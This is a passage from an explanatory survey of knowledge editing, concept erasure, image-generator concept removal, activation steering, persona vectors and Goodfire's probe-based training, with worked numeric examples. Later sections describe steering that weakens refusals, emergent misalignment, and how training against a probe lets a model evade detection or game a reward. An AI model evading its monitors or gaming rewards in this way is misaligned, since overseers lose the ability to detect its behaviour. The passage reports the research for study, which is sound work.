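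Some facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, resisted all the methods tested. All of this work also concerns facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) examined a different kind of knowledge, judgments about whether statements like "soil absorbs oil" are plausible. In GPT-2 models that hadn't been trained for the task, causal tracing showed no pattern. After training, it showed one, and the important places included the verb and the object as well as the subject. An adapted version of MEMIT then corrected the larger model's mistakes better than further fine-tuning did, by about 11 points on a standard accuracy score (F1) on each of two datasets. So the method extends beyond encyclopedia facts, but one can't assume that the last token of the subject is always the place to edit.

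### Putting some directions off limits

New facts arrive over months rather than in one batch of 10,000, and each round of edits shifts the answers to old keys a little more. In the example, one update that shifts the answer to (1, 0) by 0.4 may be tolerable, but a hundred such updates could add up to a much larger error.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping all the old answers exactly as they were by restricting every row of the change D to the null space of the old keys. This space is the set of directions orthogonal to every old key, so Dkᵢ = 0 for each of them. AlphaEdit builds a matrix P that removes the part of any change outside this space, and applies it before calculating the update.

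In the two-dimensional example, suppose the aim is to protect (1, 0) completely. The first entry of the second row then cannot change, so the second entry has to make up the whole gap of 2, and the row becomes (0, 3). The new key still returns (1, 3), and (1, 0) returns exactly what it did before. The disturbance to (0, 1) rises from 1.6 to 2, and the weighted total rises from 3.2 to 4, so for a single edit the result is worse than ROME's by ROME's own measure. The advantage is that the disturbance to (1, 0) stays at zero after any number of such edits.

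In this example, though, C has a 1 for the direction (0, 1), so that direction isn't really unused. Strictly speaking, the null space is empty and no edit is possible. Real models have the same problem. Fang and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and find that its eigenvalues, which measure how much the old keys lie along each direction, are rarely exactly zero. They therefore treat every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused. The mathematical guarantee holds only for an exact null space, so in practice the protection is approximate.

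The AlphaEdit paper tested its method with 2,000 CounterFact edits in rounds of 100. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy, 94.2% on generalization and 67.9% on specificity, while MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%. On GPT-J, where MEMIT already did well, the gain was mostly in specificity, which rose from 63.6% to 75.5%. Even with AlphaEdit, Llama 3's specificity was well below the unedited model's 89.5%, so the edits still affected some facts they should have left alone.

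Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same three scores on the original models, and an efficacy of 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. The method failed on two other small models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, with efficacy below 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the models' architecture is the cause. Gemma-2, for instance, rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the running vector, but the calculation assumes that the output is added unchanged. The scores on the original models also fell steeply somewhere between 2,000 and 5,000 edits.

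### The editors of 2026

The scores so far come mostly from methods published between 2022 and 2024. Work from 2026 has improved on them and changed the explanation of why AlphaEdit works.

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that AlphaEdit's matrix P leaves almost every change to Llama 3 8B as it was, because only a few dozen directions are above the threshold. Switching P off barely changed the scores in most of the settings they tried. When they lowered the threshold so that P removed more, specificity improved but efficacy and generalization dropped sharply, because the directions it removed also carried information needed for the new facts.

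Most of the benefit came from another part of AlphaEdit, a penalty on large changes that Fang and colleagues had added to keep the calculation stable. In the example, the first entry is protected, so the calculation only has to find a change x to the second entry. Without a penalty, minimising (x − 2)² gives x = 2. With a penalty of x², minimising (x − 2)² + x² gives x = 1, so the new key returns 2 instead of the correct 3. Real settings are much less drastic, but they also sacrifice a little accuracy on the new fact to keep the weight changes smaller. When Yang and colleagues made the penalty very weak, all three scores collapsed.

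The paper's own method, FisherEdit, drops P and sets a separate penalty for each weight. It runs the original model on 1,000 exam questions and measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight in the matrix. The average squared sensitivity is the weight's Fisher value, F. Changing a weight by d adds a penalty of F × d², so the edit mostly changes weights that the model's other answers don't depend on.

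The table gives their CounterFact results for models edited in a sequence of rounds, as efficacy / generalization / specificity in percent.

| Editor | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 33.8 / 36.5 / 68.2 | 37.3 / 40.9 / 65.5 | 36.1 / 39.1 / 69.3 |
| MEMIT | 48.0 / 47.6 / 52.5 | 64.2 / 62.4 / 55.9 | 71.4 / 69.5 / 55.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 / 90.2 / 73.3 | 100.0 / 64.2 / 66.4 | 99.5 / 75.8 / 72.8 |
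| FisherEdit | 99.9 / 90.9 / 75.7 | 99.9 / 71.1 / 66.7 | 99.4 / 79.5 / 73.3 |

FisherEdit's lead over AlphaEdit is small, and most of it is in generalization on Qwen and Olmo. Results vary more between models than between the two best editors. Qwen2.5 still favours the old answer on nearly three in ten rewordings of the edited statement, but almost never on the statement itself.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the same family of methods with a single objective, which has one weight on getting the new facts right and another on preserving the old ones. Making the first weight infinite gives ROME's exact rule, and making the second infinite gives AlphaEdit's null space, with MEMIT in between. They also examine why inserting 10,000 facts one by one ruins a model when inserting them in one batch doesn't. Part of the reason is that most sequential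 methods calculate each gap from weights that earlier edits have altered, so errors compound. Their version always calculates the gap from the original weights and keeps a running total of all the keys so far. For edits to a single layer, they prove that this gives exactly the matrix that one batch would have given.

They tested it on Qwen3 8B with 10,000 CounterFact edits, made one at a time. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's most probable one, a stricter measure than Meng and colleagues used. The success rate was 98.8% after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. On reworded prompts, it was 54.4% and then 49.0%. The model kept its original output on only 11.3% of unrelated prompts after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000, so the last 9,000 edits did little further harm. On zsRE, a set of ordinary factual questions, the success rate after 10,000 edits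 was similar, at 90.9%, but the other results were much better. The success rate on reworded prompts was 84.5%, and the model kept its original output on 37.2% of unrelated prompts.

*ALOE* (2026) uses a stricter measure of efficacy, which requires the model's output to match the target exactly. Under this measure, ROME and MEMIT lost almost all of their efficacy over a long series of CounterFact edits on two Llama models. An efficacy of 99% in one paper and 50% in another may therefore describe much the same edited model, so comparing editors requires checking how each paper defines efficacy.

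### Longer answers and newer models

The facts in CounterFact have answers of a word or two. If the new knowledge is a paragraph, a single value vector at the last token of the subject has to encode the whole text. *DynEdit* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3 8B with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output's wording matches the target. On a set of long free-form answers, the unedited model scored 20.1, and editing raised the score only slightly, to 23.6 with ROME, 25.0 with MEMIT and 21.4 with AlphaEdit.

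DynEdit edits many positions along the answer. It first measures how uncertain the original model is about each token of the target text. The model tends to be uncertain about names, dates and other content words, which are also the hardest to edit. DynEdit then moves a window along the text, taking smaller steps where uncertainty is high, and gives the uncertain tokens more weight in each edit. Built on MEMIT, it scored 91.6 on the original questions and 80.3 on rewordings. On a version of CounterFact scored the same way, it scored 95.1 and 44.9, so rewording remains a weak point for this method too.

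Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has many smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so there is no single obvious matrix to edit. *MoEEdit* (2026) adapts fact editing to this design and tests it on Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

The main alternative to all these methods is retrieval, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A retrieval system stores new facts separately, looks up the relevant one when a question comes in, and adds it to the prompt. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches under conditions closer to practical use. Every method that changes weights fell well short of its near-perfect scores on single edits, while the retrieval methods remained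 effective for both single edits and long sequences of edits.

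## Removing a concept from a model's representations

ROME and MEMIT replace one answer with another. Someone who uses a language model to screen job applications may instead want it to stop using a concept, such as the applicant's gender. Deleting names and pronouns from the applications helps only partly, because other words also correlate with gender. Concept erasure therefore works on the model's representations, the activation vectors it computes from each text.

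A common goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the vectors with a lower loss than a constant guess. The loss is the penalty for inaccurate probabilities that the classifier is trained to minimise. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. A constant guess gives every applicant the same probability of being a woman, such as 40% if 40% of the applicants are women.

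### From repeated projection to one formula

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender from a model's representations, then removes from every representation the component along the classifier's weights. That classifier now gives the same answer for every input, but a new one can often predict gender using another direction. INLP therefore repeats both steps until no new linear classifier predicts gender better than guessing.

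"Null It Out" tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe, an older system that assigns each word one fixed vector. Each round of INLP trains a linear classifier to predict a concept, then removes the direction the classifier used. Before any removal, a linear classifier told male-biased words from female-biased ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%, about chance. Ten rounds lowered it to 54.4%, while removing ten directions that people had picked, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. So the vectors encode gender in many ways that people wouldn't think of. A small neural network, which isn't limited to linear rules, still scored 85.0% after all 35 rounds.

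*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that most of INLP's repetition was unnecessary. Removing just one direction, the difference between the two groups' average vectors, hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed why one direction is enough by proving that vectors are linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same mean. A linear classifier's average score for a group is the score it gives to the group's mean. With the usual (convex) losses, the spread of vectors around that mean can't lower the average loss. So if the groups have the same mean, the classifier can't do better than giving every vector the same answer.

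An eraser only has to make the means equal, and many matrices would do that. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance each vector moves. It first centres the data and "whitens" it, which means rescaling it to have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. It finds the part of each whitened vector that lies along directions correlated with the concept, reverses the whitening on that part, and subtracts the result from the original vector:

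r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the data, W does the whitening, W⁺ reverses it, and P keeps only the part correlated with the concept. If there are two groups whose means differ by d, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the data, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − d · dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

LEACE is the ROME update applied to the identity matrix, with the mean difference d as the key and zero as its new value. Both methods make the smallest disturbance that maps the key to its new value.

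Suppose two equally common groups have means that differ by (2, 1), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1.

- Σ⁻¹d = (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1).
- dᵀΣ⁻¹d = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.
- From each centred point (x₁, x₂), LEACE subtracts (2, 1) multiplied by 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂.

This is the same as multiplying each centred point by the matrix with rows (0.5, −1) and (−0.25, 0.5). The mean difference (2, 1) becomes (1 − 1, −0.5 + 0.5) = (0, 0), as required. The average square of the multiplier 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂ is 0.0625 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. Since (2, 1) has squared length 5, the average squared change is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

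Plain orthogonal projection, the method from 2022, also subtracts a multiple of (2, 1), but the multiplier is 0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂. The average squared change is then 5 × (0.16 × 4 + 0.04 × 1) = 3.4. LEACE changes the points less because it relies mostly on the second coordinate, which varies less from point to point and so gives a cleaner signal of the group.

The difference in the number of dimensions INLP and LEACE delete is larger for concepts with many categories. In a test on BERT, an early language model from Google, the concept was part of speech, with 18 categories. INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than guessing. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions and left no information about part of speech that a linear classifier could use.

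Belrose and colleagues also tested LEACE on short biographies labelled by gender and profession. A classifier that predicted professions from BERT's vectors was 79.3% accurate before erasure and 77.3% after. Among people in the same profession, the typical gap between its accuracy for men and for women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But a classifier trained on linearly guarded vectors can evidently still be unfair. When they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, its overall accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

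LEACE does so little damage that researchers can apply it at every layer of a model in turn to test how much the model relies on a concept. Erasing parts of speech this way from Meta's LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. An orthogonal eraser raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than predicting words from their frequencies alone (2.90). A test using only the orthogonal eraser would have greatly overstated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

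### What equal means leave open

Suppose half of one group sits at −1 and half at +1, while everyone in the other group sits at 0. Both means are 0, so the data is linearly guarded, but squaring the numbers separates the groups perfectly. If the groups are equally common, even a cutoff at 0.5 classifies 75% of the points correctly. This is possible because the guarantee applies to the loss, not to accuracy.

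The next layer of a network may apply such a nonlinear rule. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines one version of this problem, in which a second classifier is trained on the erased vectors, for example to predict professions, and an observer sees only its answers. If the classifier chooses between two professions, the observer can't infer gender from the answers, at least under a simplifying assumption about the probabilities the classifier outputs. With more than two, the observer can. For example, people might form four clusters, one in each quarter of a graph, with women at the top right and bottom left and men in the other two. The means for women and men are equal, but a classifier with four classes can identify the quarter, and therefore the gender.

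They then looked for such leaks in the biographies by training the second classifier to reveal as much about gender as possible. With 4 to 8 classes, its answers revealed almost everything. This is a worst case, because an ordinary profession classifier isn't trained to leak. The result matters for language models because their last step is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, one for each token. Earlier work had assumed that this step couldn't recover an erased concept because it is linear, but choosing a token from the scores isn't linear.

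Erasure can also remove too much. If most of the nurses in the data are women, erasing gender may remove part of what identifies a nurse. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second condition to LEACE's. Its eraser, SPLINCE, must send the concept's direction to zero and keep the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task's labels unchanged. Of all the erasers that do both, SPLINCE changes the vectors least.

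In the example above, suppose the task correlates only with the first coordinate, so its direction is (1, 0). LEACE changes this direction to (0.5, −0.25). SPLINCE has to keep (1, 0) unchanged while sending (2, 1) to zero, and only the matrix with rows (1, −2) and (0, 0) does both. Protecting the task direction here doubles the average squared change to the representations, from 2.5 with LEACE to 5.

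Holstege and colleagues proved that retraining an ordinary linear classifier on the erased vectors, without a penalty on large weights, gives exactly the same predictions with SPLINCE as with LEACE. SPLINCE can therefore only help if the retraining includes such a penalty or if the later layers stay unchanged, as they usually do in a large language model. To test the second case, they gave three Llama models unfinished sentences such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of "he" versus "she" as the next word. Each profession had a score for male stereotype (high for "plumber") and one for factual gender (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" are multiplied when each score rises by one unit, written as stereotype / fact. A value of 1 means no effect.

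| Model | No erasure | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 / 15.71 | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.79 / 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 / 20.20 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.81 / 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 / 19.02 | 0.88 / 7.68 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

Both erasers removed the stereotype's effect. SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE, but on the two Llama 2 models it increased that effect by more than half, so the behaviour changed even though the covariance was preserved. The authors also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, and that they have no theory of when it should beat LEACE.

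In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) first transform the representation vectors so that the unwanted concept and the task share less information, then apply an existing concept-erasure method. This raised accuracy on the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, while leaving a similar amount of the concept behind.

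### Attributes that leak within a task

The INLP paper warned that gender might be unpredictable across a whole dataset but still predictable among the nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that this kind of leak is unavoidable under common conditions.

The main example is a hospital that wants to share vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The vectors should not reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, which is a sign of past treatment. However, 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A perfect linear score, equal to 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, would therefore average 0.88 for the tube group and 0.11 for the rest, even though it contains no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. Global guardedness forbids any difference between these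 averages. To keep the diagnosis in the vectors, the eraser has to compensate, for instance by lowering the scores of tube patients by 0.77 within each diagnosis. The data then passes the global test, but the score now reveals who has a tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

He and colleagues proved more generally that if the task and the attribute are correlated, no eraser can linearly guard the attribute both overall and within each task group while keeping a linear signal for the task. SPLINCE keeps that signal by design, so it must leave some linear information about the attribute within the task groups.

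They propose a variant called TC-LEACE, which equalises the means within each diagnosis and leaves the overall correlation alone. The table gives results on X-rays not used to fit the eraser. Each number is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the classifier detects | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
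| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Chest tube within a diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube within a diagnosis, linear or small neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovers most of the lost accuracy on collapsed lungs, but it hides the tube no better than LEACE does, and neither hides it well from a neural network. A common check is to train and test a linear classifier on the same data that LEACE was fitted to. That check would have revealed none of this, because the classifier scores exactly 0.5 on that data by construction.

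In a second test, on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, the advantage of TC-LEACE appeared only for the strongly correlated pairs. Most pairs were weakly correlated, and the advantage across all 85 was not statistically significant. In all four image models, an attacker could still recover 91.5% to 97.3% of what it could find out within a task group before LEACE was applied.

### Stopping an image generator from drawing something

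All these erasers try to stop a classifier from detecting a concept in a model's vectors, but people who release image generators usually want to stop the model from drawing it. Achieving one goal doesn't guarantee the other. Given the prompt "in the style of Van Gogh", a generator may produce a bland landscape while its activations still distinguish Van Gogh from other painters. A concept that no linear classifier can detect at one layer may also still affect the picture through a later, nonlinear step. Probes measure whether the concept is detectable, and finished pictures show whether the model still draws it. The same distinction applies to removing hazardous knowledge from language models.

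Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the 2023 method of Gandikota and colleagues, makes a concept unproducible by fine-tuning. At every step, a diffusion model predicts the noise to remove, guided by the prompt. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model and gets two predictions from it, one with the prompt "Van Gogh" and one with no prompt. The difference between them is what pulls a picture towards Van Gogh. ESD then trains the model to respond to "Van Gogh" with

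prediction without a prompt − η × (prediction with "Van Gogh" − prediction without a prompt)

where η is a positive number that sets the strength. After training, the name pushes pictures away from the style. The method needs no example pictures, because the original model supplies the targets. Gandikota and colleagues built it to remove nudity, artists' styles and kinds of object. For nudity they trained the layers that don't read the prompt directly, so that the erasure would depend less on the wording.

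Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues published in 2024, needs no training. The prompt enters Stable Diffusion through cross-attention, in which fixed matrices convert the vector for each word into information the picture can use. UCE treats these matrices as memories, much as MEMIT treats an MLP. The vectors for the words to erase are the keys, and their new values are whatever the old matrix W returned for a replacement word. If c is the vector for a word and c* the one for its replacement, UCE finds the matrix W′ that minimises

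sum over erased words of ‖W′c − Wc*‖² + sum over protected words of ‖W′c − Wc‖²

This has an exact solution, so one calculation can erase many concepts at once. The method was designed to remove styles, objects and explicit content, and to reduce bias, such as an image generator's tendency to draw nearly all doctors as men.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They took ten easily recognised kinds of objects, erased five at a time, and generated 500 pictures of each kind. An image classifier then produced the five most likely labels for each picture. An erasure succeeded if the erased object was missing from those labels, and a protected object counted as preserved if it appeared among them. The last row is their own method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE).

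| Method | Erased objects gone | Protected objects still drawn |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 100.0% | 49.5% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% |

UCE got a perfect score for erasure but lost about half the pictures it should have left alone. The methods did better on nudity. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector found exposed body parts in 2.36% of the pictures after ESD, 3.42% after UCE and 1.53% after AGE. There is no reliable detector for artists' styles, so Bui and colleagues judged erasure indirectly, by how well the pictures matched the prompts and how much they differed from the original model's pictures. None of these tests measures the activations, or whether a determined user can bring the concept back.

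### Choosing what to draw instead

An image model still has to generate something when a user asks for an erased concept. Many erasure methods redirect the request to a fixed, generic target, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. Bui and colleagues found that this choice of target causes much of the harm that erasure does to other concepts.

They chose 25 concepts in five families, including dogs, vehicles and musical instruments, and erased one at a time using an empty prompt as the replacement. Erasing a concept mostly harmed others in the same family. After they erased the English springer, a breed of spaniel, the model could no longer draw one and became much worse at drawing other dogs, but it still drew nearly all the vehicles and instruments as well as before. The exceptions were bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) and oboes, which got worse whichever concept they erased.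 The original model had drawn these correctly only about 60% of the time, so concepts that a model draws less reliably may be the most easily damaged.

Next they erased the same concept with seven replacements. A synonym caused the least harm, but it often failed to erase the concept because the model kept drawing the same thing. Unrelated concepts did about as much harm as the empty prompt. The best replacement was a closely related concept, such as another spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck. This makes sense if a small change to what the model draws needs only a small change to its weights.

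AGE finds such a relative automatically. It adds two errors: how far the edited model's response to the erased word is from the original model's response to the replacement, and how much the edit has changed the response to the replacement. Training adjusts the weights to make the total small, while a search over replacements tries to make it large. The first error steers the search away from synonyms, whose pictures already resemble the erased concept. The second steers it towards concepts the edit disturbs most, which are usually close relatives. The replacement can also be a blend of several words. When the researchers erased nudity, the search settled on words such as "model", "drawing" and "toy", and the edited generator still drew bare feet.

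## Adjusting a model's traits, after training and during it

The erasure methods described so far target something a model can draw or detect. Developers also want to adjust traits that affect answers on any subject, such as how much a model flatters the user or how often it makes up facts. They usually do this by steering, which starts from the same quantity as LEACE, the difference between two groups' average activations. LEACE removes that difference, whereas steering adds a multiple of it to every activation while the model runs.

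### The arithmetic of steering

For flattery, the two groups are responses that flatter the user and responses that don't, and the vector comes from their activations at one layer:

v = average over flattering responses − average over plain responses

While the model runs, the researcher replaces each activation vector h at that layer with h + αv. A positive α should produce more flattery and a negative α less.

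Suppose, with invented numbers, that the flattering average is (3, 1) and the plain average is (1, 2), so v = (2, −1). The dot product v · h is a flattery score, which is 5 for the flattering average and 0 for the plain one. If the activations before a new response are (2, 2), the score is 2. Adding −0.4v changes them to (1.2, 2.4) and lowers the score to 0. The researcher can therefore use the same vector to measure the trait and to change it.

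Unlike LEACE, steering leaves the concept detectable. It shifts every activation by the same amount, so the differences between them remain, and a newly trained classifier could still tell flattering responses from plain ones. The shift changes the input to the later layers even when the text has nothing to do with flattery, which may be one reason steering tends to have side effects.

The method works for many traits, including the tendency to refuse harmful requests, so it can also weaken a model's safeguards.

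### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates the first step. The user supplies a trait's name and a short description, and the program generates prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, then computes the difference in activations between the two. The researchers tested this on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They focused on three traits: sycophancy (insincere flattery), hallucination (making up facts) and "evil". They also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

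Adding the sycophancy vector made the models flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent information, so the vectors have a causal effect. That doesn't prove that the researchers found where the models normally produce these traits. An earlier experiment had tested that question by steering randomly chosen attention heads towards truthfulness.

The vectors also predicted behaviour. The researchers wrote instructions ranging from ones that discouraged a trait to ones that encouraged it, and measured the model's activations before it began its response. The more strongly the trait's vector was present in those activations, the more the response tended to show the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes later work that built ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" dimensions of human personality, and combined them by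 addition and subtraction to adjust several traits together.

Fine-tuning can also give a model traits that nobody meant to teach. For instance, training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Anthropic's researchers built datasets that cause such shifts. One contained maths problems with wrong answers, and models trained on it became more sycophantic, more likely to make things up, and more "evil".

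The first method, subtracting the trait's vector after training, reversed the change in personality but also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge and reasoning.

The researchers then tried adding the vector during training, which can keep the model from learning the trait even though it pushes the activations toward that trait. In the example above, suppose the training examples fit best at a flattery score of 5, and the model's activations score 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they raise the score to 5. But adding v also raises the score by 5, since v · v = 5. If the researchers add v throughout training, the score already fits the examples, so training does little to change the weights in this respect. When training ends, the researchers stop adding v, and the score returns to about 0.

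Anthropic compares this "preventative steering" to a vaccine. The method kept the traits down with little or no loss on MMLU. The test favoured the method, though, because the researchers knew which trait each dataset would induce and had its vector ready. A developer who doesn't expect a trait won't know to add its vector.

Screening the training data helps with part of that problem. Before training, the researchers estimated how far each example would push a model towards a trait, based on how the example activated the trait's vector. They scored examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and trained models on either the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring ones or a random selection. Models trained on the highest-scoring examples showed more of the trait than those trained on random examples, and models trained on the lowest-scoring ones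 typically showed less.

This still held after another language model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining high-scoring examples also looked harmless to people. Requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. Screening also doesn't change the model's internals, so it avoids the side effects of steering. A developer still has to choose which traits to screen for.

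### Choosing what a model learns from an example

Goodfire wants to use interpretability throughout training, an approach it calls intentional design. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, gives the example of a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate all the time. The developer wants only the improvement in maths.

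To separate them, Goodfire looks at the gradient, which indicates how the model's numbers would have to change to make the training text more likely. It compares the gradient g for the activations with the features from a sparse autoencoder, where fᵢ is a feature's direction and sᵢ is its strength at a given token:

effect on feature i = average over tokens of sᵢ × (fᵢ · g)

Because the features have labels, a person can see roughly what a model would learn from the text. The list for the pirate text included maths and pirate-speak, but also encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So".

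Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient and training on what remains fails. Training on the text still rewards talking like a pirate, so gradient descent finds another way for the model to represent it. The results on concept erasure make this plausible, since a small neural network could still find gender in word vectors after INLP had hidden it from linear classifiers. Preventative steering avoids the problem by removing the training pressure to talk like a pirate.

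Goodfire says that other algorithms do let a developer choose among the lessons, and that they all follow a principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is how networks compute gradients), but its essay doesn't detail them. Goodfire also acknowledges that the pirate problem has ordinary solutions, such as training on pairs of answers with and without the pirate talk. It hopes its approach will let a developer make the choice for every example without collecting more data. Eventually, a language model with a written set of principles might make the choice instead. Goodfire says its current techniques handle only fairly simple behaviours and small circuits.

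In April 2026 Goodfire launched Silico, which it describes as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs the experiments. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, gives the price as $1,000 a month per user for corporate customers. Working directly with Goodfire's engineers can cost millions. Much of the product page is about diagnosis, such as checking whether a prediction rests on a spurious correlation or finding out why a model fails. The page also offers to improve a model's behaviour, but it reports no test results.

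### Using probes to reduce hallucinations

Goodfire's first published demonstration of intentional design concerns hallucinations, and all the figures for it come from the company. *Features as Rewards* uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text, the text is scored, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Scoring is difficult here because someone has to look up each biographical detail to find out whether it is true, and training needs a very large number of such checks.

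The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5, a Google model with access to web search, check a sample of claims made by Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model. They then trained probes to predict the verdicts from Gemma's activations. The full system works in four steps:

1. One probe picks out the specific claims in Gemma's text that might be false.
2. Another probe estimates whether each of these claims is a hallucination.
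3. When it flags one, Gemma writes several candidate corrections or retractions into the text.
4. Two further probes grade the candidates, and training uses the grades as the reward.

About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500. Using Gemini as the judge throughout would have paid for three to five steps.

On 999 test prompts, the system reduced hallucinations by 58% with no loss on standard benchmarks. Only about 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. About 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, so that later sentences didn't build on earlier mistakes. The remaining 12.5 came from fixing the individual claims. Gemma without this training, but with the same probes and inline corrections, reduced hallucinations by around 31%. So roughly half of the effect needs no change to the weights, and running the trained model without the probes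 would presumably give only the 10 points.

Gemma's activations contain information about which claims are false, but its output doesn't reflect it. Goodfire offers several possible explanations. People often ask language models for fiction, so a model may not treat a request as a test of factual recall. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers. Or the part of the network that checks facts may have little connection to the part that generates text.

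### Does training on a detector ruin it?

Some safety researchers worry that Goodfire's method might make the probes less reliable as evidence. A probe is good evidence about a model partly because nobody has trained the model to score well on it.

Suppose a developer adds the flattery score v · h to the training loss. Training can lower the score by making the model flatter less, or by shifting its activations away from v while later layers pick up the trait from another direction. The gradient of v · h with respect to h is v, so training pushes the activations away from v whether or not the output becomes less flattering. If the model keeps flattering, the developer can no longer detect it with v, which is worse than having a flattering model and a working detector.

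Goodfire agrees that simple versions of training against a probe fail in this way. To avoid this, it runs the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes text written by the model being trained, and the probes score the copy's activations. No gradient passes through the probes, and changes to the activations of the model being trained can't affect the score unless they change the text.

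The hallucination experiment supports this. Goodfire reports that after billions of tokens of training with the probes as the reward, they worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. If the objection were right, they should have worked less well. But this is a single result, for one behaviour in one 12-billion-weight model, from a company that sells the technique.

A frozen copy also doesn't stop the model from learning to write text that scores highly without being any better. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Two small studies from 2026 suggest the risk is real.

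In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly. They found that a linear probe could identify correct solutions almost perfectly, but when they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. The same thing happened in a model three times the size. They attribute the difference between safe and unsafe use of the probe to how the reinforcement learning is set up.

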